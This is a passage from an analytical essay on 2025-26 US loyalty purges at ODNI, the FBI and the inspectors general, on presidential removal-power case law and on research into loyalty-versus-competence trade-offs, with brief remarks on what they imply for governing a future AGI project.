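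There was a good case for a smaller ODNI. The office had grown to about 2,000 people, some of whom duplicated work done elsewhere. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a limit of 650. Senior Democrats agreed there was room for responsible reductions. A spokeswoman told Reuters that Gabbard's first cuts had saved nearly $1 billion.

Gabbard presented the plan as more than a way to save money. In ODNI's *ICYMI*, a collection of her remarks, she complained of bureaucracy and waste and also promised to "root out those deep state actors". "Deep state" is Trump's term for officials who, he believes, secretly work against him. Like Schlesinger's cuts at the CIA in 1973, Gabbard's had a sound purpose and a political one. She published no method of selection that would show which one decided each case.

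Gabbard and Trump also revoked security clearances, a tactic Lewis Strauss had used against Oppenheimer. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of the former officials who had signed the 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's emails. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 more people in August 2025, including an officer who was working undercover.

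Gabbard resigned in May 2026 to help her husband through cancer treatment. Her relations with the White House had been uneven, but there is no good evidence that Trump forced her out. She had also served Trump in ways outside a DNI's normal work. In January 2026 she was present when the FBI searched an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, and seized more than 650 boxes of records from the 2020 election, in which Trump falsely claims to have won Georgia.

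### Pulte's weeks as acting director

William Pulte persuaded Trump to make him acting DNI by promising to fire more of ODNI's staff. According to a senior official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he mainly meant people who had not done well at other agencies and supposed "deep state" officials who sympathized with Democrats. Pulte did not have a security clearance at the time. Gabbard had planned to leave on June 30, but he pushed for an earlier date and took over on June 19.

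Pulte's record alarmed senators of both parties more than his inexperience did. As a housing regulator, he had used mortgage records to accuse several of Trump's opponents of fraud, including New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and Senator Adam Schiff, who had led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial. All denied wrongdoing. A judge dismissed the case against James because the government had appointed the prosecutor unlawfully, and by July 2026 his other referrals had led to no charges. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the country did not need a "weaponized" DNI.

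Congress's one strong means of pressure was the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and was about to expire. Lawmakers refused to renew it, even for three weeks, while Pulte was about to take over as acting director of national intelligence. Trump then nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor in New York and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, on the advice of CIA director John Ratcliffe. But Trump would not withdraw Pulte, whom Congress could not remove, and Section 702 lapsed.

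Trump explained openly why he liked the arrangement. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that Pulte was "less shackled" as an acting director, according to ABC News' *Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say* (2026). An acting head makes no promises to senators at a hearing and, if he does not want the permanent job, has no reason to care how they will vote. He can make unpopular changes quickly and leave his successor to say that they are done. The timing of events in 2026 shows how much this mattered:

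| Date | Clayton's nomination | Cuts at ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Trump announces it | |
| June 17 | Trump tells Clayton not to attend his hearing | |
| June 22–23 | | Pulte fires six people and sends 45 back to their home agencies |
| July 10 | | Pulte announces a third round |
| July 15 | Clayton testifies | |
| July 21 | The committee approves him, 9 to 8 | |
| July 26 | | Pulte announces the end of a fourth round |
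| July 28 | The Senate confirms him, 51 to 47 | Pulte announces a fifth, "near final" round |
| August 3 | Clayton takes office | |

Trump said he stopped the June hearing because the Senate should first confirm a replacement for Clayton as prosecutor. The delay gave Pulte about another month.

Accounts of the first removals differ. *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*, by Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, describes the six as Gabbard's political appointees, while CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* calls them a mix of career and political staff. One of the people Pulte forced out was Will Ruger, the deputy who oversaw the President's Daily Brief. Ruger had opposed military action against Iran before he joined the government, according to Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026),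 and the United States was at war with Iran when he was removed. No one has shown that he lost the job because of his views. He was also Gabbard's deputy, and new agency heads often replace their predecessor's deputies.

Some evidence is consistent with honest streamlining. A source told CBS that the people removed had either no tasks or outdated ones. Another source told Lillis and colleagues that Pulte was consulting career officials about whom to cut. The National Counterterrorism Center lost few people, though many had expected Pulte to cut it deeply.

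About 20 people left or lost their posts at the National Intelligence Council, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and ODNI put the council's head on leave, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Saving money is a poor explanation for these losses, because removing 20 people from ODNI's staff of well over a thousand saves almost nothing. The losses badly weakened the council, which had contradicted the president on Venezuela a year earlier and also assesses foreign interference in American elections.

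The total number of staff cut from ODNI is uncertain. ODNI had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and 1,300 when Gabbard left, a fall of 35 percent. It lost about 200 people between June 1 and late July, although some of them left before Pulte arrived. On July 28 he claimed a reduction of about 30 percent within weeks. If he was counting from 1,300, that would leave roughly 900, but he would not give the Senate Intelligence Committee the data to check his claim. Many of those he boasted of firing had only returned to their home agencies, where the government still pays them, so the cuts reduced federal spending much less than they reduced ODNI's staff.

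Himes and Warner wrote to Pulte on June 22 that no one in an acting capacity should make major structural changes to ODNI, especially without consulting Congress. Republicans had mostly dropped their objections by then. One Republican Senate staffer told Lillis and colleagues that Pulte's willingness to "gut the bureaucracy" was an advantage. The Daily Wire reported that some conservatives still worried that a weaker ODNI could not keep the other agencies in check.

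Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, found that Pulte had not used secret intelligence to go after Trump's opponents, which was what critics had feared most. Officials told them that he had time only for the firings. Ratcliffe also got in his way. In July the two men shouted at each other about how much to black out in documents on the 2020 election, and Pulte, who wanted to release more, gave in. Ratcliffe is also a Trump loyalist, but he had more influence than Pulte and an interest in protecting his own agency's secrets. This kind of rivalry is a real check, but it depends on having several agencies with separate heads, and an AGI project that answered to one person would lack it.

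Democrats who had welcomed Clayton's nomination turned against him at his hearing, where he would say only that Joe Biden had been "certified" as president in 2020, not that he had won. Warner also opposed Clayton, although he called him a "vast improvement" on Pulte. By then ODNI had lost nearly half its staff, mostly without the Senate's consent. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Clayton to bring back the three centers that Gabbard had dismantled, but he would not promise to do so. A director who wanted to rebuild ODNI would find it difficult, because the office borrows most of its analysts from other agencies, and officers now try to avoid the postings they used to compete for.

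## Firings at the FBI, the dismissed inspectors general and the courts

At the intelligence agencies, most of the people who lost their jobs over loyalty were senior officials. At the FBI, the administration also fired ordinary agents and analysts who had investigated Trump or his supporters. Many of them have sued, as have inspectors general, a prosecutor and other dismissed officials, so the courts have had to decide how much protection they had from being fired.

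### The FBI since January 2025

Christopher Wray resigned as FBI director in January 2025, more than two years before his ten-year term ended, because Trump intended to replace him. Brian Driscoll, an agent who had led hostage rescue teams, was acting director until the Senate confirmed Kash Patel in February.

On January 31 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general and one of Trump's former criminal defense lawyers, ordered Driscoll to remove a group of senior executives. Bove wrote that he did not trust them to carry out the president's agenda. He also demanded the names of the thousands of bureau employees who had worked on cases from January 6, 2021, when Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. Driscoll resisted, according to the Associated Press' *FBI agents and analysts fired for roles in Trump classified files probe*. The bureau at first handed over only employee numbers, but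 it supplied the names within a week.

Agents sued to stop the Justice Department from disclosing the names of January 6 investigators. On July 17, 2025, Judge Jia Cobb dismissed the suit. She accepted that their fear was genuine but found the danger of retaliation too speculative, according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Agents Lose Court Battle Over Jan. 6 Investigators List* (2025). The next month the FBI ousted several senior officials tied to the January 6 cases, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

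Driscoll lost his job in the same round. So did Steven Jensen, who ran the Washington field office and its roughly 2,000 employees, and Spencer Evans, whose recent cases included the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas (Michigan Public (2025)). Each man received a one-page letter that cited only "Article II", the part of the Constitution that gives the president executive power (Vandergriff (2025), *Driscoll, Jr. v. Patel*). The three sued in September. They allege that Patel admitted the firings were probably illegal but went ahead to keep his own job, according to States United, a group that represents scholars supporting them (*Driscoll v. Patel*). No court has tested this allegation yet.

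At his confirmation hearing, Patel promised senators that nobody would be fired over the cases they worked on. Such a promise has no more legal force than the ones Elliot Richardson gave the Senate about Archibald Cox in 1973.

In February 2026 Patel fired agents and analysts who had investigated Trump's handling of classified documents. That investigation led to the 2022 search of Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, and to dozens of felony charges. Nine of those Patel fired sued on October 15, 2026, asking for their jobs and back pay. *Fired FBI agents sue Kash Patel to get jobs back* (Walker, 2026) reports that his letters had accused them of "poor judgment and a lack of impartiality" that led to the "political weaponization of the government". He has also told Congress that employees he fired had "weaponized" the bureau.

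The general charge has some basis, since the FBI seriously misled the surveillance court about Carter Page in 2016 and 2017, and a new director could fairly discipline people who abused their powers. But Patel has not publicly shown that these nine agents did. Their suit says they belonged to counterintelligence and counterespionage squads, were assigned to the case by the bureau, and had never been investigated by it for misconduct. A judge had approved the search. Another judge, Trump appointee Aileen Cannon, later dismissed the charges because of how the Justice Department had appointed the special counsel, which the agents were not responsible for.

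Patel also had a personal interest in the matter. As a podcaster, he had called the agents who searched Mar-a-Lago "corrupt government gangsters". The firings came after he told Reuters that investigators on the case had subpoenaed his phone records. Patel had been a witness in the investigation, so the subpoena may have been routine, and he should have let someone else judge the people responsible for it. According to the suit, he also skipped the administrative inquiry that FBI policy requires before discipline.

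The speed of the firings may also have done harm. Jeremy Linton, one of the nine, was managing several dozen counterintelligence cases on Iran. He says he lost his job three days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, with no chance to hand over the cases or pass on what he had learned.

The plaintiffs in a March 2026 class action allege that more than 50 FBI employees were fired without due process (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Garman v. Patel* (2026)). The FBI Agents Association, which has thousands of members, has filed a brief supporting them, according to the Associated Press' *3 FBI agents fired over Trump investigation get broad backing in lawsuit* (2026).

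On the evidence so far, these firings are a loyalty purge, and a clearer one than Hegseth's at the Pentagon, because the administration chose whom to fire based on the investigations they had worked on. Later events at the Justice Department also suggest a purge. In September 2025, days after Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against James Comey, prosecutors charged the former FBI director with lying to Congress. A judge dismissed that case and the one against Letitia James because the prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed.

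### The inspectors general

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of his term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. The White House personnel office sent them two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to offices, computers and networks. One of those fired was Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office would probably audit an AI project run by the military.

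Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires or the detailed reasons that Congress has required since 2022. The White House called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and government lawyers argued that the notice rule was unconstitutional.

Trump had a partial precedent in Ronald Reagan, who dismissed every inspector general when he took office in 1981 and rehired some after members of Congress objected. But Reagan acted before the 2022 rule existed. Trump also spared Michael Horowitz, who had criticized the FBI's Russia investigation. This suggests that Trump was choosing among the inspectors general, not simply clearing out the previous administration's people.

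Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that she saw no irreparable harm, which a plaintiff must show to get a reinstatement order, because Trump could send Congress the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. She put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's removal power. By late July 2026 the two sides were still preparing their next motions, and the court had granted no relief.

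It is hard to fault the judge, since the most she could have restored was a month in office.

Meanwhile Trump filled the posts. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, an adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, as inspector general for that secretary's department. Trump also replaced the acting inspector general at the Education Department, René Rocque, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing her inquiry into staff cuts. Inspectors general who owe their jobs to the people they inspect may still do the job honestly, but Congress created these offices so that oversight would not depend on their honesty.

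### From Myers to Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how officials take office but, apart from impeachment, has no rule for removing them. The Supreme Court has developed the other removal rules case by case.

*Myers v. United States* (1926) concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. President Woodrow Wilson had fired him without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held that the law was invalid. He argued that a president must carry out the laws through others and so must be able to remove those he no longer trusts.

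Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the causes the law required. The court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC mostly made rules and judged cases, and so did not use the president's executive power at all. Congress relied on this decision to set up dozens of commissions whose members a president could remove only for cause.

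The court narrowed the exception in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), holding that Congress could not give for-cause protection to a single director who ran an agency with broad powers. After that decision, Congress could give it only to members of expert commissions without much executive power and to "inferior officers" with limited duties. An inferior officer is someone with significant authority who works under a higher official.

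In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, and told her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued, and on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to remove officials who use his power at will.

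Roberts's best argument is that when one elected person is in charge, voters know whom to blame when the government does something badly, whereas an "independent" commission often answers to powerful members of Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed to more than a century of such commissions and asked why an agency that sets interest rates should be exempt when others are not. The majority's weak answer was that the Federal Reserve follows a separate tradition going back to the first national banks.

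The accountability argument also depends on voters being able to see what the government is doing. They mostly can with the FTC, but they could not with Hoover's FBI or the NSA's secret surveillance after 2001, and they would see even less of a classified AI program.

The decision did not resolve the status of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly address inferior officers or ordinary civil servants. On the same day, the court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her seat. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets that ruling as upholding the governors' for-cause protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it narrow, because the administration lost for not giving Cook a chance to argue her case.

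*Slaughter* changes nothing for the current heads of the security agencies, because they never had for-cause protection, but it matters for any new agency. If Congress created an AI commission modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission, as some people want, it probably could no longer give the members the for-cause protection that the atomic energy commissioners had. An exception might cover a body that only studied AI systems and published its findings, but almost certainly not one that operated such a system for the military or the police.

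The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission may act. Unlike job protection, such rules would not stop a president from firing members who objected, but the commission might then lack the votes to act until the Senate confirmed replacements. Inaction is a sensible default when a commission controls a dangerous AI system, but a bad one in an emergency, and the rules would fail if the people operating the system ignored them.

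### Dismissals at the CIA and in the civil service

CIA staff have had weak protection for much longer. The National Security Act of 1947 let the agency's director dismiss an employee whenever he thought it advisable in the national interest. In 1982 the agency dismissed a covert technician, known in court as John Doe, after he told a security officer that he was gay. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court held that judges may not review whether a dismissal under this law was justified, but may hear a claim that it violated the Constitution. Doe went back to the lower courts and finally lost in 1993.

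The fired FBI employees also rely heavily on constitutional claims, mainly that the bureau punished them for their supposed political views and gave them no hearing. Patel's February letters may have helped their claim to a hearing, because the Constitution can entitle people to one to clear their names when the government publicly accuses them as it fires them. A letter that cites only Article II might not trigger that right.

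Most other civil servants can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the board has lost its independence. Trump fired its former chairwoman, Cathy Harris, and an appeals court held that Congress could not restrict his power to remove her. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case the day after *Slaughter*. In March 2026 the board's two remaining members accepted the administration's view that the attorney general may fire immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction. The full Federal Circuit has agreed to review that decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).

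The administration has also created a job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff who influence policy. People in it lose most of their protection against firing, and officials expected it to cover about 50,000 jobs. The argument for it is that officials who shape policy should answer to the elected president. But according to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026), the category also includes the lawyers who draft the appeals board's decisions. Those lawyers are supposed to judge firings impartially, and the government can now fire them much more easily.

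### What the lawsuits have won

The administration fired Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, in February 2025 after blaming her for payments for migrants' hotel rooms in New York. She appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where government lawyers argued that the board had no jurisdiction because the firing rested on the president's constitutional power. When she went to court instead, they argued that she should have gone to the board. Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected this change of position.

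On July 21, 2026, Judge Nachmanoff of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for Comans on three of her seven claims in *Comans v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It was the first decision after *Slaughter* to uphold civil service protection. Nachmanoff relied on an 1886 case about a Navy cadet engineer, in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers. Baker and colleagues argue that such limits leave the president in control, because he can fire a superior who can overrule an inferior officer's decisions. Their argument is persuasive, but the administration disputes it, and the Supreme Court may well have to settle the matter.

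Comans won in court after waiting 17 months, but she did not get her job back. The judge ordered only a hearing at which she could answer the allegations against her, Law&Crime reported.

Other cases have gone no better, with one exception:

| Official | Removed | Result in court | Back in office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight inspectors general | January 2025 | Judge found the firings illegal after eight months; no relief by July 2026 | No |
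| Hampton Dellinger, special counsel for whistleblowers | February 2025 | Court orders kept him in office for about a month, until an appeals court allowed his removal | No |
| Mary Comans, emergency agency finance chief | February 2025 | Won on three claims after 17 months | No |
| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC | March 2025 | Won in the trial court, lost in the Supreme Court after 15 months | Briefly, in 2025 |
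| Maurene Comey, federal prosecutor | July 2025 | Judge let her suit go forward after nine months | No |
| Driscoll, Jensen and Evans, FBI | August 2025 | No ruling on the government's motion to dismiss by late October 2026 | No |
| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | August 2025 | Supreme Court ruled for her after ten months | Never left |
| Nine FBI agents and analysts | February 2026 | Sued in October 2026 | No |

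Cook kept her seat because a judge issued an injunction while she sued, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* describes, and the higher courts left it in place. The Supreme Court's final judgment requires Slaughter to pay the government $1,547.53 in costs.

The most encouraging case for the fired FBI staff is that of Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter and a highly rated former federal prosecutor in New York. Prominent Trump supporters had called for her removal because of her father, and the only reason the Justice Department gave her was Article II of the Constitution, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Comey v. DOJ* (2026). Judge Jesse Furman held that she could go straight to federal court because Congress had sent disputes under the civil service law to the appeals board, and the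 government had not used that law to fire her (NOTUS). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge challenge an Article II dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). The government could close this route by citing the civil service law next time, but it would then have to give a reason for the firing and defend it.

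Two ordinary rules of court procedure together make it hard to block a firing or quickly reverse it. Before a firing, judges tend to find the threat too speculative, as Judge Cobb did with the agents on the January 6 list. Afterwards, they tend to treat a lost job as a harm that money can repair, so they don't reinstate the official while the case is pending. Both rules make sense for an ordinary employer, but the main harm from a purge at a security agency falls on the public, because someone else now directs the agency, and paying the fired official doesn't undo that.

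The lawsuits can still win plaintiffs back pay, force officials to explain themselves under oath and make the next administration more careful. If Driscoll's allegation about Patel is true, the public will probably find out only through a trial.

### Congress and the 2026 midterms

Congress has mostly asked questions. Charles Grassley and Richard Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump about the fired inspectors general, and other senators filed a court brief supporting those dismissed. The committee questioned Patel at an oversight hearing on September 15, 2026, according to *The Atlantic can pursue FBI records in fight with Kash Patel* (Walker, 2026). Hearings have put on the record Patel's charge that his targets "weaponized" the bureau, but they have not produced proof of it.

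Senators used to press the White House harder about removing inspectors general. In 2020 Grassley put holds on two of Trump's nominees, which blocked quick votes on them, until the White House explained why it had removed two inspectors general. In the fall of 2025 Senate Republicans changed the rules so that a majority can confirm a large group of lower-ranking nominees in one vote. They had a reasonable complaint, since Democrats were slowing down nearly every nominee, but the change also weakened holds, which individual senators of either party could use against a purge.

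The pending defense bills would require the secretary to explain the removal of a general. As the dismissed inspectors general learned, such a requirement does little for the person removed if no court will enforce it in time.

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. A party that takes over a chamber controls its committees and can subpoena documents and witnesses that the old majority did not seek. It can also refuse to pass spending bills unless they include conditions. A Senate majority can reject nominees, though Trump has shown with Pulte how much an acting official can do in the meantime.

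New laws are much harder to pass, because Trump can veto them. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from the agencies it has created. Convicting an impeached official requires two-thirds of the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

Congress has more influence over a president before it gives him something he wants. Its refusal to renew Section 702 in June 2026 helped bring about Clayton's nomination, though not Pulte's removal. Its letters about people already fired have not led to any reinstatements. An AGI project would need a lot of money and probably new legal powers. Congress could attach conditions to both at the start, when the president would have a strong reason to accept them.

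## What research finds about choosing loyalty over competence

Leaders who replace able officials with loyal ones usually expect the replacements to be less competent. Economists and political scientists have studied why leaders accept this loss of competence and how large it is. Some of their best evidence comes from American agencies and Brazilian schools. The rest comes from dictatorships and applies less directly to the United States.

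### Why a leader might prefer a weaker aide

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) presents what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a ruler hires a vizier, or chief minister, whom plotters may try to win over. A competent vizier can tell which plotters will probably win, so he can betray the ruler only when the plot is likely to succeed. A mediocre vizier can't tell, so joining any plot is a gamble for him and staying loyal is usually safer.

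Threats only partly deter betrayal, because a ruler must survive a betrayal to punish it. Vulnerable rulers therefore have the strongest reason to hire mediocre people.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice between loyalty and competence. Suppose an aide has competence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a probability *p* of betraying the leader. The leader gains 100*c* if the aide stays loyal and loses 200 if the aide betrays him. The aide's expected value to the leader is then (1 − *p*) × 100*c* − 200*p*.

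| Aide | Competence | Chance of betrayal | Calculation | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.80 × 90 − 0.20 × 200 | 32 |
| Loyalist | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.98 × 60 − 0.02 × 200 | 54.8 |
| Expert whom the leader trusts more | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 200 | 75.5 |

The leader prefers the loyalist to the first expert, even though the expert is 50 percent better at the job. If the expert's chance of betrayal falls to 5 percent, with his competence unchanged, he becomes much the better choice. At about 12 percent, the leader would be indifferent between the two. The leader acts on his own estimate of this chance, so if he wrongly suspects his experts, he will choose as badly as if they really were plotting.

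The choice also depends on how much the leader would lose if betrayed. If he would lose only 50, the first expert would be worth 62 and the loyalist 57.8. A leader who would only be embarrassed by a betrayal should therefore hire the expert, while one who might be killed probably should not. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin show how the preference for loyalty can reinforce itself. Repression makes a ruler's fall less likely but worse for him, so he puts even more weight on loyalty, and then nobody who knows better is in a position to stop a disaster like Mao's Great Leap Forward.

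The example takes the chances of betrayal as given, whereas Egorov and Sonin derive them from the vizier's incentives. Even so, in the Moscow Times article *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called their work a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another explanation for why rulers choose mediocre ministers, based on what subordinates could do elsewhere. An able subordinate can expect a decent job under the next ruler, so he has less reason to keep the present one in power.

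### Political appointees in American agencies

Most American evidence on the harm to performance comes from George W. Bush's administration, which graded federal programs. The White House budget office and the agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program's purpose, planning, management and results, and the answers were combined into a score from 0 to 100, with results counting for half. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) matched 614 graded programs to the heads of the bureaus that ran them and compared the scores of programs under political appointees with those under career civil servants.

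Programs under career managers averaged about 70 points, compared with 63.5 under Senate-confirmed appointees and 59 under other political appointees. Appointees tended to run larger bureaus with more expensive programs, which may be harder to manage. After Lewis adjusted for the programs' type, size and political origins, their programs still scored 5 to 6 points lower. That gap is modest, roughly the distance between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

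Experience explained much of the difference. Bureau heads who had worked in the bureau before scored 4 to 6 points higher. Ten more months in the job added another 2 to 2.5 points, though the benefit ran out after seven to ten years. Career heads had been in their posts for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed heads. Appointees had more business experience and slightly more education, but Lewis found no sign that business experience or advanced degrees improved scores.

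Bureau heads with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between appointees and career managers. Taken at face value, this means an appointee with a fixed term would outscore a career manager without one. Job security may matter more than who chooses the manager. But only 7 percent of the programs had a head with a fixed term, and Congress may give fixed terms mainly to agencies whose work is technical and easy to define. A fixed term also does little good if the president ignores it, as happened with James Comey and Christopher Wray at the FBI.

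There are good reasons to treat these scores with caution. Bush's own budget office had the final say on them, and programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower than similar ones created under Republicans, so opinions about policy probably affected the grades. Lewis argues that any bias would have favored Bush's appointees, so the true gap might be larger. Presidents might also send appointees to the most troubled bureaus. Lewis tested for this and found no evidence that it explained his results, but a statistical test rules it out less reliably than random assignment would. More than a third of the programs also handed out grants, which has little in common with counterintelligence.

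A political appointee isn't necessarily a loyalist. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) comes closer to the question of loyalty by separating appointees who came from the president's campaign or party from other appointees. It compared performance scores for 1,016 programs and found that those run by campaign and party appointees scored lower than those run by either other appointees or career managers. Presidents often give campaign veterans jobs as a reward for service, though some of them are very able.

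### What appointees do better

Performance scores don't measure most of what presidents want from appointees. The Heritage Foundation has argued that appointees have a vital role that most career executives would not enjoy, which is to push and publicly defend the president's agenda. Without such appointees, an agency may wait out an elected president, as Richard Helms's CIA did with Nixon's order to cut costs.

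Lewis's data give this argument some support. Bureau heads who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14.5 points higher than those who had not on questions about a program's purpose and design. Lewis interprets this as skill at turning political wishes into a clear purpose for a program. The graders worked for the president, so a high score on these questions partly shows that his staff liked the program's purpose, which is close to what responsiveness means. But political experience did not raise total scores. Gallo and Lewis also concede that appointing campaign and party people gives presidents political capital and "arguably improves accountability", according to the summary in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013).

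Agencies may work better with a mix of political and career staff than with either alone. Lewis cites a 2006 study he wrote with George Krause and James Douglas, which compared the tax revenue American states forecast with the revenue they collected. The most accurate forecasts came from agencies with an appointed director and protected career staff, or with a career director and staff who could be fired at will. Presumably, political and career officials correct each other's biases.

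Intelligence analysis is more like revenue forecasting than like running a grant program, because analysts and forecasters both make predictions that someone in power may want to slant. The finding suggests that a politically chosen DNI or CIA director won't necessarily ruin an agency's estimates as long as the analysts below are secure. If so, firing Michael Collins and Maria Langan-Riekhof from the National Intelligence Council did more damage than choosing a partisan director. But the finding may not apply to intelligence, because tax collectors learn within a year or so whether a forecast was right, while an intelligence agency may never find out.

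### When a new party replaces the staff

The strongest evidence on mass replacement of staff comes from Brazil, where mayors control many local jobs. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Luck largely decides very close races, so the two groups should be alike in other ways, which makes this comparison closer to an experiment than Lewis's.

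The new parties replaced managers and ordinary staff across several public services. The share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher in towns where the party had changed, and most of the hiring took place within months, according to Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco in *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*. Pupils in town-run schools then scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower on tests, enough to move the median pupil to about the 47th or 48th percentile. Scores did not change in schools that the mayor did not control, which makes it unlikely that wider trouble in the town caused the drop. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results.

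The effect is small, and the study's design can't fully separate the effect of replacing staff from that of other changes a new mayor makes to schools. Benjamin Marx, Vincent Pons and Vincent Rollet applied a similar method to close national elections and found that countries tended to perform better after a change of leader, perhaps because new leaders work harder to build a reputation. The two results are compatible if voters benefit from new leaders but are worse off when those leaders replace the staff.

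ODNI lost nearly half its staff in a year and a half, a larger disruption than the Brazilian schools went through, but it shrank rather than filling up with newcomers. Gabbard and Pulte therefore did not have to train many beginners, though the office lost whatever the departing analysts knew.

### Armies organized to prevent coups

Dictators who fear their own officers make the trade-off on a much larger scale. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines the steps Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria took to prevent military coups. Their rulers gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one and had several security agencies watch the officers and one another. They also trained regular officers well in technical skills, and spent heavily on all these measures.

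The methods kept the rulers in power for a long time. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. The last brought Hafez al-Asad to power, and he ruled until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein survived a disastrous defeat in 1991 and fell only to a foreign invasion.

Choosing loyalty weakened their armies. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet tanks. Egypt gave them to the units that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria withheld them from the divisions that made the first assault and gave some to Asad's own guards. In Iraq, the army's chief of staff later said he had been unaware when the Republican Guard, Saddam's second army, invaded Kuwait in 1990.

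Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, looks at how armies promote officers, train, give orders and share information. An army preparing for war promotes people who perform well, trains hard in large groups, lets commanders in the field decide and passes information freely. A leader who fears a coup tends to do the reverse, because the skills that win battles are also useful for seizing a capital. Talmadge places the United States close to the first type, along with Israel and North Vietnam.

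Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* mainly compares North and South Vietnam from 1954 to 1975. Both governments faced a dangerous enemy, so both should have wanted the best army they could get. But South Vietnam's first president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had weak political institutions and good reason to fear his own generals. He promoted officers for loyalty and divided their authority, and in 1963 they overthrew and killed him anyway. The Communist Party in the North had a firm hold on power, so it had less reason to fear capable commanders. The book also compares Iran and Iraq in the 1980s and shows that an army's practices can change as its leader's fears change.

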